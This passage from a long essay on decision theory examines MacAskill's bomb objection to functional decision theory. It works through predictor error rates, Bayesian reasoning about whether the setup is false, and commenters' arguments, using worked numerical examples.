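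The harder problem is getting 300,000 trials with agents that would take Left on seeing a bomb, since the predictor's error rate for those agents is the one that matters. Watching people play the repaired game would miss most of her mistakes. When she forecasts Left she leaves the box empty, and nobody finds out what the agent would have done with a bomb in it. A predictor who tossed a coin would be wrong about half of all ObeyBots, but every game would look like a success. Those who found a bomb would take Right, as she had forecast, and the rest would take the empty Left box, also as she had forecast.

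The predictor's only visible mistake is an agent taking a box with a bomb in it. If such deaths are rare, the predictor may be good at recognizing Left-takers, or she may predict Right for everyone and rarely meet a Left-taker.

A randomized experiment could distinguish a predictor who tracks how people decide from one who relies on a superficial correlate of their choices, such as a gene. Under the pragmatic version of FDT, the agent runs such trials on anyone who claims to predict it, checks their track record, and asks whether the claim fits with everything else the agent knows. It should be highly skeptical of someone who claims to see the future, and moderately skeptical of someone who only claims to read intentions.

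An experimenter could estimate the predictor's error rate for Left-takers in the bomb case. The predictor would seal her forecast in an envelope, and the experimenter would then toss a coin to decide whether to put a realistic but harmless bomb in Left, whatever the forecast was. Some subjects would take Left even with the bomb in it. The experimenter could open their envelopes, and the proportion containing a forecast of Right would be an estimate of the error rate.

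Such an experiment would be difficult to run without deceiving the subjects, who must believe that the bomb is real and that the forecast determined whether it is there. If they knew about the coin, even a committed follower of FDT would take Right, since the bomb would no longer depend on what they would do. And few people are likely to take the bomb. If one in a thousand of those who saw it did so, the experimenter would need about 600 million subjects to get 300,000 useful results, because only half of the subjects would see a bomb.

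Soares thought believing in a predictor was much less of a stretch than Achmiz made out. Soares gave the example of a girlfriend who often reasons correctly about whether Soares will be hungry at dinner, and offered to act as the predictor in a small-stakes game against Achmiz, whose way of making decisions was by then clear to everyone reading. This is a good answer for Newcomb's problem, where the predictor only needs to be right slightly more than half the time. The bomb case needs a far more accurate predictor. Someone who foresees a partner's dinner plans 99 times out of 100 is impressively accurate, but at that rate an agent who values their life at $10 million should still pay the $100.

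### Deriving the rate from how the predictor works

People can infer that a calculator will add correctly from understanding how it works, without testing every possible sum. The agent might learn the predictor's error rate in the same way. Soares suggested imagining an agent that has examined the predictor's hardware and source code.

Hardware faults would then set one limit on the predictor's accuracy. Hard disk manufacturers typically quote about one unreadable error for every 10^14 or 10^15 bits read. Even at the lower error rate, reading a single bit is a billion times more likely to fail than the predictor is supposed to be, and simulating a human being would involve an enormous number of bits.

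Engineers can compensate for unreliable parts by using several of them. Suppose a random fault makes a single run of the simulation give the wrong answer once in a million times. If the predictor ran it on nine machines and took the majority answer, she would be wrong only if at least five machines failed. There are 126 ways to pick five machines out of nine, so the chance of this is about 126 × 10^-30, or roughly 1 in 10^28. Seven machines would not quite be enough, since the chance of at least four failures is about 35 × 10^-24.

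This calculation assumes that the machines fail independently. If the scan of the agent's brain missed something, or the program contains a bug, all nine machines will give the same wrong answer, and adding more machines won't help. The extra machines are hardly necessary for FDT's purposes anyway, because a single machine with one random fault in a million runs is already ten times more reliable than FDT requires for an agent who values their life at $10 million. The agent needs to know whether the simulation is faithful.

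Testing can help. The pragmatic proposal is to feed two processes a wide variety of inputs, look for one on which they differ, and, if none is found, provisionally treat them as equivalent over the range tested. The predictor could compare the simulation with the living agent on thousands of everyday choices. But the choice that matters is whether to burn to death to save $100, and a simulation that matches the agent on every everyday choice might still get this one wrong. She can hardly test this choice directly, because that would mean giving the real agent a real bomb.

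The agent's confidence in the error rate is also limited by how well it understands the predictor. In Soares's example, the agent studies the predictor's code at length and ends up 90% confident that the setup works as it seems to. The other 10% covers the possibility that it has misunderstood the code, that cosmic rays hit the computer, or something else. Soares chose these numbers for illustration, but they are reasonable for an agent inspecting a complicated machine. Even with a proof that the design fails once in 10^24 runs, the agent should be little more confident in that error rate than it is that it has read the design correctly. This leaves aside how seeing a bomb should affect that confidence.

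### Where does the rare error come from?

An error rate measures only how often the predictor is wrong. Who gets hurt also depends on how the errors happen, and commenters on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* had at least two different mechanisms in mind.

Achmiz described a slip on the agent's side. The predictor has good grounds to predict that the agent will take Right, so she puts a bomb in Left. As the agent reaches for Right, a cosmic ray that no predictor could have foreseen strikes its brain, and it grabs Left instead.

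Slips of this kind endanger Right-takers, which is the reverse of what the earlier table of outcomes would suggest. A Right-taker faces a bomb in nearly every game, so if its hand slips it dies. A Left-taker whose hand slips takes Right by mistake and loses $100, because the predictor had correctly left Left empty. If σ is the chance of a slip and D the cost of death, the expected costs are:

- Left-taker: σ × 100
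- Right-taker: (1 − σ) × 100 + σD

The Left-taker does better whatever σ is, as long as death is worse than losing $100. If all of the predictor's errors were slips by the agent, there would be no threshold, and FDT would recommend Left however often they happened. But then the bomb case would not arise, because an agent that consistently takes Left would never see a bomb. The only people to burn would be those who meant to take Right and pay the $100 but took Left by mistake.

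A deliberate Left-taker faces a bomb only if something goes wrong on the predictor's side. A cosmic ray might hit her computer during the simulation, or she might predict Left correctly and then put the bomb in by accident. The result is the same for the agent, so ε_L, the error rate for Left-takers, should include the chance of either.

In Soares's simpler model, the predictor has a 2 in a trillion trillion chance of being stumped and guessing at random. Otherwise she reasons her way to the right answer. Half of her guesses are wrong, which gives MacAskill's error rate of 10^-24. Because she guesses at random, the rate is the same for Left-takers and Right-takers, so the simple threshold formula applies unchanged. Soares agreed that if the predictor is stumped, the agent does best to avoid the bomb. But the agent can't tell whether she was stumped, and so has to choose one response to a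 bomb for both cases.

It matters a great deal that the predictor guesses at random when she is stumped, because she could follow a fixed rule instead. If she always leaves the box empty in those cases, no Left-taker ever dies, however often she is stumped. If she always puts in a bomb, the error rate for Left-takers is twice what it would be with a coin toss. When she is stumped only 2 times in a trillion trillion, the choice of rule makes no practical difference. But suppose she is stumped once in 10,000 times and the agent values its life at $10 million. If she tosses a coin, a Left-taker dies once in 20,000 games, which is often enough that FDT recommends Right. FDT recommends Left if she leaves the box empty instead.

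The predictor's error rate also probably varies between agents. An agent that takes Right without deliberating is easy to simulate. One that weighs the arguments for and against FDT in front of the bomb, and could be swayed either way by a small consideration, is much harder to simulate, so an error rate averaged over simpler agents would greatly underestimate its chance of dying.

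## Does the rarity of the error answer the objection to functional decision theory?

Defenders of FDT often answer MacAskill that a Left-taker would almost never burn. They say he has picked the one game in a trillion trillion where the policy goes wrong and ignored all the games where it saves $100. But FDT also recommends Left when the predictor errs one time in a hundred, provided that the possible loss from taking Left is small enough, so a Left-taker's loss need not be rare.

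### The plane, the bet and the lottery ticket

Heighn's *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* quotes a commenter, Vaniver, who said that MacAskill's objection is like calling the victims of a plane crash morons for boarding. The passengers had to judge the flight by what they knew when they got on, and flying is very safe.

Demski made the same point with a gambler who takes a bet at a trillion trillion to one in their favor, loses, and complains that the bet no longer looks rational. Demski also explained that the earlier odds matter under FDT because it includes them in the decision problem. If MacAskill had described only a bomb in Left and a $100 fee for Right, with no predictor, the problem would have been exactly the same under CDT and EDT but radically different under FDT.

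The blogger Bentham's Bulldog rejects this kind of defense in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), arguing that the rarity of the case doesn't matter because the agent is certain what will happen if it takes Left. A commenter replied with a parody called Lottery Decision Theory, in which you can pay $100 for a ticket with a one in a trillion trillion chance of winning $1 million. The commenter asked whether you should buy it, keeping in mind that, unbeknownst to you, this is the one time you would win. The ticket is worth $10^-18 on average, so buying it is a terrible decision even if the example uses the one ticket that wins. The commenter thought MacAskill had likewise built FDT's failure into the question.

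JBlack applied the argument to an imagined population of two billion people who face the boxes every day, half of them Left-takers and half Right-takers. Each Right-taker pays more than $30,000 a year. The Left-takers pay nothing, and one of them dies every few trillion years. JBlack asked which group was better off, but later withdrew the argument over the meaning of the error rate.

### Can the gambler still back out?

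Achmiz agreed that Left would be perfectly reasonable if the boxes stayed closed until after the choice, since it would then be a gamble with better odds than people accept when they cross the street. But the boxes are open, so unlike a gambler, the agent knows the result before choosing.

This difference weakens all three comparisons. The crash victims could not get off the plane once they knew. A closer parallel would be a passenger who learns at the gate that this plane is going to crash but boards anyway because planes rarely crash. The lottery parody depends on the words "unbeknownst to you". As another commenter pointed out, if you *knew* that the ticket would win, you should obviously buy it.

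Vaniver gave a better example in the same comment as the plane, and it doesn't involve rare events. A predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin. You get $2 if you win and owe $1 if you lose. Nobody enforces the bet, so you can back out after losing. But if you win, the predictor pays only if she predicts that you would have paid after a loss. People who pay their losses make an average of 50 cents per game, and people who back out make nothing.

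A loser in this game is in much the same position as the agent looking at the bomb. The coin has landed, the loser knows the result, and paying can only make them a dollar poorer. Under MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, they should therefore back out. Vaniver thinks they should pay, because being willing to pay wins $2 in the other half of cases. Anyone who agrees has a reason to doubt the principle, and that reason can't be that losing is rare, since it happens half the time. But the examples of the plane and the gambler give no reason to pay to someone who would back out.

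Another participant in the discussion with Achmiz described a loan. Bob will lend you $1,000 if you repay $1,100 in a year, and he has psychologists who can reliably tell what you would do in any situation. There is a tiny chance that in a year you will be able to save your life only by keeping Bob's money. He lends only to people who would repay him even then. The participant thought you benefit from being that sort of person, because you certainly get the loan and will almost certainly never have to die to repay it.

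Achmiz disagreed, but did not object to a version in which you let Bob implant a device that kills you if you don't repay. Achmiz distinguished "pay up or die" from "pay up and die". The participant replied that in the unlikely emergency you would be dead either way. Achmiz's position is consistent, but because it does not depend on the size of the risk, it means turning down a useful loan to avoid a commitment that would almost never matter.

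### What happens at an error rate of 1%?

Suppose the predictor errs once in a hundred times. She puts a bill for $1,000 in Left, instead of a bomb, if she predicts that the agent would take Right on seeing it. Anyone who then takes Left has to pay the bill. Right still costs $100. The agent is an ordinary person who has a use for money but will never meet a predictor again.

A Left-taker expects to lose 0.01 × $1,000 = $10.

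A Right-taker expects to lose 0.99 × $100 = $99.

By the threshold formula, FDT recommends Left whenever the error rate is below 100 / 1,100, or about 9%. The error rate here is only 1%. One Left-taker in a hundred sees the bill, knows that Left will cost $1,000, and takes it anyway to save $100. If the error rate were 9%, nine in a hundred would do this, and FDT would still recommend Left, because a Left-taker would expect to lose $90 and a Right-taker $91.

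If JBlack's two billion people faced these boxes with a 1% error rate, each day 10 million Left-takers would knowingly lose $1,000 each. Left-takers as a group would still be much better off, losing an average of $3,650 a year each, compared with about $36,000 for Right-takers.

JBlack also wrote a version of the bomb case with only money at stake. According to JBlack, an agent following FDT would lose $1,000 whenever that option is available, even though the agent could always lose only $100. JBlack left out extremely small probabilities, and also death by burning, because some people claim that such a death is infinitely bad but don't live as if it were. JBlack thought that decision problems work best with modest sums, and that torture and murder tend to "bypass rationality". Achmiz found a money version less interesting, and thought a decision theory ought to give sensible answers about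 life and death too.

Bentham's Bulldog gives a case with a higher error rate in which the stakes are still high. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is 99.9% accurate simulates you and guesses whether you would painfully cut off your leg, for no benefit, thirty years after waking. She wakes you only if she guesses that you would. FDT recommends cutting off the leg. Bentham's Bulldog considers this crazy because you have already been awake for thirty years by then.

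In this case the loss isn't rare. If W is the value of waking up and K is the harm of losing a leg, and the predictor is equally accurate about everyone, a person who would cut off the leg expects 0.999 × (W − K), and a person who wouldn't expects 0.001 × W. Cutting is the better policy unless losing the leg is nearly as bad as never waking up. But practically everyone who wakes up under this policy has to cut off the leg, so a defender can't reply that the loss will almost never happen.

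The defender can also reply that those who lose a leg have had thirty years of life in return. This makes the leg case resemble Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a traveler from the desert only if he predicts that the traveler will pay him once they reach the city. Achmiz would pay the driver because the traveler has received something worth far more than the payment. The unlucky Left-taker in the bomb case has received nothing. The leg case still differs from the hitchhiker in that nobody gains from a severed leg, whereas the driver gets the traveler's money.

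Critics of FDT therefore don't need an astronomically small error rate. If it is irrational to accept a loss that you can see and could easily avoid, then it is irrational to pay the $1,000 bill. A predictor who is right 99% of the time is not far-fetched. MacAskill's figure of 10^-24 arguably makes the objection look weaker than it is, because defenders of FDT can reply that the case would never come up.

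Defenders of functional decision theory need to do more than say that the error never happens. They have to say that a Left-taker who is looking at a bill for $1,000 should take it because the policy of taking Left does better on average. This position is consistent, and the average clearly favors it, with a cost of $10 against $99. But it commits them to the claim that the earlier odds still count once the agent has seen how things turned out, and critics reject that claim.

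Lower stakes don't always favor the critics. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* also considers a milder case than the bomb, in which a near-perfect predictor threatens to publish an embarrassing secret unless you pay him $100. Like the ransomware attacker, he has no reason to threaten people he expects to refuse. Occasionally he will mistakenly threaten someone who refuses, and that person will suffer an embarrassment that is worse for them than losing $100. They are in the same position as the Left-taker with the bill. Yet refusing to pay a blackmailer doesn't seem crazy, even to people who think taking the bill would be.

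### Soares's three games

In the comments on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, Soares predicted that critics would object that he would still take the bomb if the predictor erred at a more reasonable rate. He answered with a game in which a player chooses low, middle or high after a die roll the player can't see has selected one of three equally likely payoff tables.

| Choice | Lowball | Highball | Extremeball | Average |
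|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $5 | $0 | $5 | $3.33 |
| Middle | $4 | $4 | $4 | $4.00 |
| High | $0 | $5 | $5 | $3.33 |

Middle has the highest average, although it isn't the best choice in any of the three games and is the worst in extremeball. Soares thought it would be unfair to call the player a fool because the game turned out to be lowball. A player who has to choose one move for a mixture of games may have to pick one that is wrong in the game a critic cares about.

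Soares then divides the bomb case into two games in the same way. In the first, the predictor is stumped and guesses, and in the second, she predicts accurately. He argues that in the second, an agent who would take Left shows that the description of the case is false.

The same division works for the $1,000 bill. A 1% error rate could mean that the predictor is stumped 2% of the time and tosses a coin. When she is stumped, a Left-taker loses an average of $500 and a Right-taker $50, so Right is better by $450. When she isn't, a Left-taker loses nothing and a Right-taker loses $100, so Left is better by $100. Weighted by how often each happens, Right's advantage is $9 and Left's is $98, which gives the same $89 difference as before. Left is a less peculiar choice than middle because it is the best policy in by far the more common of the two games.

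Achmiz replied that the agent does not have to pick one move for a mixture of games, because it can choose "knowing which game you're playing". This would be a good reason not to play middle in Soares's example. A player who could see the die would choose low in lowball, high in highball and either in extremeball, winning $5 every time.

Whether the agent in the bomb case knows which game it is in depends on how one divides the games. The agent knows there is a bomb in Left, and for Achmiz that settles the matter, because Left is then fatal however the bomb got there. But the agent can't tell from the bomb whether the predictor was stumped. Soares's argument requires the agent's response to a bomb to be a single move that counts both in the game where the predictor was stumped and in the game where it reasons accurately about that response.

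The three tables can't establish this. What the player would do in lowball has no effect on the payoffs in highball, so looking at the die does the player no harm. Soares's example shows that a sensible choice can be the wrong one in a particular game, which Achmiz had already accepted for closed boxes. It doesn't show that an agent should stick to such a choice after looking. Vaniver's coin bet does address that point, because a person who would back out after losing also gets nothing when they win.

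### What does the tiny error rate do?

With an error rate of 10^-24, an agent that values its life at $10 million and follows FDT's advice to take Left has an expected loss of $10^-17, compared with $10 in the version with the bill. The small expected loss matters to someone choosing a policy, but it doesn't help a Left-taker who sees a bomb, because that agent loses just as much however rare such cases are.

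A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's critique illustrated how small the risk is with a thought experiment. God tosses a coin when creating the universe, making every bomb live if it lands heads and a dud if it lands tails. An agent then faces the boxes once a second for the whole history of the universe. You almost certainly couldn't tell from the results how the coin had landed.

A Left-taker would almost certainly never have seen a bomb, even if it had faced the choice once every second since the universe began. The universe is about 4.4 × 10^17 seconds old and the predictor errs once in 10^24 predictions, so the chance of seeing even one bomb is about 1 in 2.3 million. With an error rate of 1%, the agent would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one within five minutes. The example shows that MacAskill's predictor is extraordinarily good, but it doesn't show that an agent should take Left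 when it can see the bomb there.

Such a tiny number may also distort people's judgement of the case. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky observed in *Prospect Theory* (1979) that people tend either to ignore highly unlikely events or to give them too much weight. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Kahneman asked people about the risk of a serious accident at a chemical plant. Their responses hardly differed whether the chance was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million, and people needed detailed comparisons with more familiar risks to tell such figures apart. MacAskill's error rate is 17 orders of magnitude smaller than the lowest of these.

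This research gives both sides a reason for caution. Readers who round 10^-24 down to zero will too easily agree that the case never happens, while those who vividly imagine burning to death may give that outcome far more weight than it deserves when comparing policies, especially since the improbable event has already occurred when the story begins.

Still, the critics' intuition doesn't seem to come from mishandling a small probability. Achmiz judged the risk correctly when the boxes were closed and objected only when they were open, when the chance that Left is fatal is no longer small. Bentham's Bulldog has the same reaction to a predictor who errs one time in a thousand. Soares has the intuition too, but he rejects it because he thinks there is a better argument against it, not because the numbers are too extreme to judge. Anyone unsure of their reaction to the bomb can consider the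 $1,000 bill instead, where the probability is familiar and nobody dies.

The tiny error rate also makes it easy to forget that Right-takers are the ones who usually see a bomb. Achmiz wrote that the predictor's forecast "has already been observed to have erred", but a bomb in Left shows only that she predicted Right. If the agent follows Achmiz's advice and pays the $100, she was correct. One defender of FDT in the same discussion noted that the scene is unlikely only for an agent that takes Left. A Right-taker nearly always sees a bomb. With equal numbers of both, a trillion trillion Right-takers would see a bomb for every Left-taker who did. "It never happens" is therefore true only of agents that already follow FDT's advice, and a follower of CDT or EDT should expect to find a bomb and pay.

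In the version with the $1,000 bill, 99% of Right-takers find a bill, compared with only 1% of Left-takers. Among agents who find a bill, Right-takers do better, losing $100 instead of $1,000. Agents who find Left empty lose nothing. Right-takers therefore do at least as well as Left-takers whatever they find, yet they lose $89 more on average because they find a bill far more often. Unlike CDT and EDT, FDT takes those percentages into account.

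## Should an agent that sees the bomb conclude that it has misread its situation?

A Left-taker should expect to find a bomb about once in a trillion trillion games. If it finds one, it can put this down to extraordinarily bad luck or suspect that something it believes about the game is false. A Right-taker has much less to explain, because it should expect to find a bomb if those beliefs are true. How much the agent should doubt its beliefs about the game therefore depends on whether it is going to take Left or Right.

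### How likely is it that the predictor erred?

A bomb in Left shows only that the predictor forecast Right. She has made a mistake only if the agent now takes Left.

Suppose for the moment that the agent trusts the story completely. Let r be its credence, before looking, that it would take Left on seeing a bomb. If it is a Left-taker, a bomb appears with probability ε, and if it is a Right-taker, with probability 1 − ε. Once the agent has seen a bomb, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the predictor erred as

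rε / (rε + (1 − r)(1 − ε)).

If an agent sees the bomb and had thought it equally likely to take either box, the probability that the predictor made an error is 10^-24, the stated error rate. If the agent had been 99% sure it would take Left, the probability is about 10^-22. For an error to be as likely as not, the agent must have been sure of taking Left to within one part in a trillion trillion.

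So an agent that trusts the story and was 99% sure of taking Left should treat the bomb as near proof that it will take Right, because in the story the predictor knows the agent much better than the agent knows itself. If one of the commenters who say they would take Left saw a real bomb in the box, by far the most likely explanation within the story would be that they were about to lose their nerve and take Right.

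### What does the bomb show about the story?

The agent may also have doubts about the story. Let q be the probability, before looking, that the story is false in such a way that the bomb's presence doesn't depend on what the agent would choose. Call this the setup doubt. Let b be the chance of finding a bomb if the story is false in this way. There are now three explanations for a bomb, and each has a weight:

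- The story is true and the agent will take Right: (1 − q)(1 − r)(1 − ε)
- The story is true and the predictor erred: (1 − q)rε
- The story is false: qb

Dividing each weight by the total gives its probability. If the agent is certain to take Left, the first weight is zero, and the odds that the story is false are qb to (1 − q)ε. Suppose the agent has a one-in-a-billion doubt about the story, so q is 10^-9, and b is 1/2. If ε is 10^-24, the odds are about 5 × 10^14 to 1 that the story is false.

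If the agent is certain to take Right, the odds that the story is false, once it has seen the bomb, are qb to (1 − q)(1 − ε), or about 1 to 2 billion. Before it looked, it put the probability at one in a billion, so seeing the bomb makes it trust the story slightly more.

The table uses the same figures for agents that are less certain of what they will do.

| Credence in taking Left, before looking | It will take Right after all | The story is false | The predictor erred |
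|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost certain | 1 in a billion | 10^-24 |
| 99% | almost certain | 1 in 20 million | 10^-22 |
| All but 1 in a million | 99.95% | 0.05% | 10^-18 |
| All but 1 in a billion | 67% | 33% | 7 × 10^-16 |
| All but 1 in a trillion | 0.2% | 99.8% | 2 × 10^-15 |
| Certain | 0 | almost certain | 2 × 10^-15 |

A genuine error by the predictor is never a serious possibility in this table. An agent that is fairly sure it will take Left should conclude that it was wrong about itself, while one that is extremely sure should conclude that it was wrong about the story. Probably no human could be sure to one part in a billion that they would knowingly burn to death to save $100. But if the agent then watches itself take Left, it can rule out having been wrong about itself, and the odds are again 5 × 10^14 to 1 that the story is false.

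The exact values of q and b make little difference at MacAskill's error rate. If b were only one in a million, the odds would still be a billion to 1 against the story. If b is 1/2, a genuine error is the better explanation only if the setup doubt is below about 2 × 10^-24. Soares's imagined agent is still only 90% confident after studying the predictor's code, so its doubt is far larger than that.

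The value of ε matters much more. In the version with the $1,000 bill, where the predictor errs 1% of the time, a Left-taker who starts with a one-in-a-billion doubt about the story and then finds a bill should put the chance that the story is false at only 1 in 20 million, and conclude that it was mildly unlucky. Even if its initial doubt had been 1%, that chance would rise only to about a third. This gives critics another reason to prefer a predictor who errs more often.

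Because the agent's doubt about the story depends on what it will do, it can also get caught in a loop. Suppose an agent takes Left if it trusts the story and Right if it doesn't. It sees the bomb, intends to take Left, and concludes that the story is false, so it switches to Right. But if the story is true, an agent that takes Right should expect to see a bomb, so it no longer has a reason for doubt and switches back to Left. Followers of CDT and EDT avoid the loop because they take Right whether or not they trust the story. An agent that takes Left whatever it comes to believe also avoids it, but it will take the bomb while almost certain that the story is false.

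### Miracles and telepathy

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume argued that someone who hears a report of a miracle should ask which would be more miraculous, the event itself or the witness's being mistaken or lying, and should reject the greater miracle. In the bomb case, the agent sees the bomb for itself but has to take the error rate on trust, since it can hardly have checked a trillion trillion predictions. By Hume's test, it should ask which would be more surprising, that the predictor made such a rare error or that someone gave the agent a wrong figure, as people often do.

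The physicist E. T. Jaynes made a similar argument in terms of probability. *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook on probability theory, discusses an experiment in which Gloria Stewart tried to guess cards by telepathy. By luck alone, she had a one in five chance of guessing each card correctly, so she could expect about 7,420 correct guesses in 37,100 attempts, give or take 77. The reported number was 9,410. The chance of getting exactly that number by luck is less than 1 in 10^138.

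Jaynes was not convinced that Stewart was telepathic. He gave telepathy some probability, but thought that deception or experimental error could explain the result equally well and were more plausible to begin with. A reader who had barely considered fraud before seeing the figures would have to take it seriously afterwards. Ricochet's *ESP and the Other Guy's Zombie Army* calls such revived explanations "zombie hypotheses".

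For a Left-taker, seeing the bomb likewise makes a hoax, a bug or a lie more likely. Jaynes noted that the less likely a result is to arise by chance, the more strongly it points to deception. Similarly, the more accurate the predictor is supposed to be, the more a Left-taker who sees a bomb should doubt the story. With q at one in a billion and b at 1/2, the Left-taker should put the chance that the story is false at only about 1 in 2,000 if the predictor errs once in a million times. At MacAskill's error rate, the Left-taker should be almost certain that the story is false.

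### What might the agent have wrong?

The story could be false in several different ways, and the agent shouldn't take the same box in all of them. The table lists the main mistakes the agent could have made and what it should do if it knew it had made each one.

| What is wrong | How often would a Left-taker find a bomb? | Best choice for an agent that knew this |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor errs more often than the agent thinks | As often as she really errs | Right on CDT and EDT; on FDT, Left only if her true error rate is below the threshold |
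| She can't read agents like this one | Often, if she forecasts Right when in doubt | Right |
| Her rule or her note is not as described | Always, if she puts a bomb in every Left box | Right, in most versions |
| There is no predictor | It depends on who put the bomb there | Right |
| The bomb is a fake | Often, if somebody has staged the scene | Left |
| The agent's memory or reasoning is faulty | Unknown | Usually Right |

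To compare these explanations, the agent multiplies each one's prior probability by the probability that a Left-taker would find a bomb if it were true. Suppose the agent had thought there was a 1% chance that the predictor's true error rate was 1 in 1,000. This explanation has a weight of 1 in 100,000, which is 10^19 times the weight of a genuine one-in-a-trillion-trillion error. The bomb would still depend on what the agent would choose, only less reliably, so this explanation isn't part of the setup doubt q.

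A small mistake about the predictor's rule could be fatal. Suppose she actually puts a bomb in Left when she forecasts *Left*, and the agent has confused *Left* with *Right*. Left-takers then nearly always find a bomb, while Right-takers nearly always find Left empty and pay nothing. The agent would have the best policy backwards, and people misremember words much more often than once in a trillion trillion times.

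It is also possible that nobody predicted anything. Soares said that if he simply woke up in a room with a bomb in the left exit and a $100 fee for the right one, he would pay the fee. He would need a lot of other evidence before he even considered that there might be a predictor who would not have placed the bomb if he were the type to take the left exit despite seeing one. So the bomb, the boxes and the fee are almost no evidence of a predictor, and the agent's reasons for believing in one must come from elsewhere.

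Of the ways the agent might have misread its situation, only a fake bomb would clearly favor taking Left. A person who came across these boxes today might well suspect a prank or a psychology experiment, but MacAskill's agent believes nobody else is alive to stage one. If an agent values its life at $10 million and chooses by what it now believes about the box, it should take Left only if it is more than 99.999% sure that the bomb is fake.

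In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill gives two replies to the objection that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of a fact about the world. The first is that people are certain of whatever they count as their evidence. The second is that he could restate Guaranteed Payoffs for agents that are only nearly certain. The second reply is enough to answer ordinary doubts about the bomb, because an agent that is 99% sure the bomb is real has nearly as much reason to avoid it as one that is certain.

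The agent might also be the predictor's simulation, but in that case the story would be true, so this possibility is no reason to doubt it.

### Which belief should the agent give up?

A commenter on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* described an agent that ought to distrust its own records. Tit for Tat is a strategy for a repeated game in which each player can cooperate or defect. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Suppose a program that plays Tit for Tat finds records of 100 rounds in which it always defected and its opponent always cooperated. That game cannot have taken place, so somebody must have given the program a false history.

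Achmiz agreed that a program with some ability to reason should suspect tampering, and said that an FDT agent that sees a bomb might well think that "something doesn't add up". But Achmiz thought it would be far more reasonable for the agent to question the predictor's supposed accuracy than to decide that the bomb was fake, because the agent can see the bomb for itself, while the accuracy is an outlandish claim about somebody long dead, whose record the agent may not fully know.

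This seems right about the order in which the agent should give up its beliefs. Eyesight is not reliable to one part in a trillion trillion either, so "I am hallucinating" would also be a better explanation than a genuine error. But sane, sober people often believe exaggerated claims and very rarely hallucinate bombs in good light. If the agent had thought there was a 1% chance that the predictor was just guessing, and a one-in-a-million chance of hallucinating a bomb, it should now consider guesswork about 5,000 times as likely as hallucination.

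Achmiz's argument only works for an agent who takes Left, though. Achmiz would take Right, which would make the prediction correct, so Achmiz could doubt the accuracy claim only because it was hard to believe in the first place.

JBlack had doubts of that kind. They said that no evidence would make them accept, in practice, that a predictor had a 10^-24 chance of being wrong. They also distrusted the supposedly safe box, reasoning that whoever set up the situation was obviously a sadist and might have put bombs in both boxes or under the floor. JBlack would still pay the $100 for what might be a slightly better chance of survival.

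### How sure can anyone be of a tiny probability?

JBlack's refusal to accept such a figure has support from research on rare catastrophes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is really the probability *if the expert's argument is sound*. Write u for the expert's figure, f for the chance that the argument is flawed, and v for the risk of disaster if it is. The overall risk is then

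(1 − f)u + fv.

In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the report would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident. A Left-taker who sees a bomb is in the same position, except that the stated probability is far smaller.

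The same formula gives the predictor's chance of being wrong about a Left-taker, where u is the stated 10^-24 and f is the chance that the argument behind that figure is flawed. With the same two chances of 1 in 1,000, her real error rate is about one in a million, and the 10^-24 adds almost nothing. If a flawed argument would mean that she was only guessing, the rate is 1 in 2,000.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a study that found errors in about 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. They suggest a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake for each simple calculation.

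"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws in an argument into those in the theory, the model and the calculation. For the predictor, the theory might be that a person's choices follow from the state of their brain, the model would be her scan of this particular brain, and the calculation would be done by the program that runs the model. All three have to be good enough for her forecast to be reliable. A program can go wrong after years of seeming to work perfectly. A standard search routine in the programming language Java had a bug that went unnoticed for nine years because it affected only very large lists.

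Ord and colleagues argue that a flawed argument for an extremely low probability is more likely to have understated the risk than overstated it, because practically any other value would be higher. They accept that nobody can rule out a flaw completely, but independent arguments for the same conclusion can reduce the chance that all of them are flawed. If each argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, it would take eight completely independent ones to bring that chance down to 10^-24. The predictor's track record and a study of how she works would provide two arguments.

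Scott Alexander's essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* makes a similar point with an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Alexander would be much less confident, because programmers write bugs and staff publish the right numbers next to the wrong candidates more than once in a billion times. Without the model, the estimate would be about 50%, and any weakness in the model should move it back toward that. By this reasoning, if the agent is 99% confident in the argument for the predictor's accuracy and would otherwise expect her to be right half the time, it should put her error rate at about 0.5%.

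People have reached figures as extreme as MacAskill's in real arguments. Alexander describes an online discussion of whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the world. One participant put the chance at 1 in 10^25, because cosmic rays had long been causing similar collisions harmlessly. But the argument had a possible gap, because black holes created by cosmic rays might fly straight through the Earth, while those created by the collider might not. Physicists later closed the gap with a different argument based on white dwarf stars. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke at a conference of a probability below 10^-40, and argues that the chance of the estimate being wrong is far higher than that.

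Alexander allows an exception for lotteries. If a billion people each have one ticket, it is reasonable to give Bob a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. The draw may be rigged, but there is no more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else. The predictor's error rate is different because there are only two boxes, and someone who knew nothing about her would expect her to be wrong about half the time. Lowering that estimate to 10^-24 requires an argument, which may be flawed.

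### Isn't very strong evidence common?

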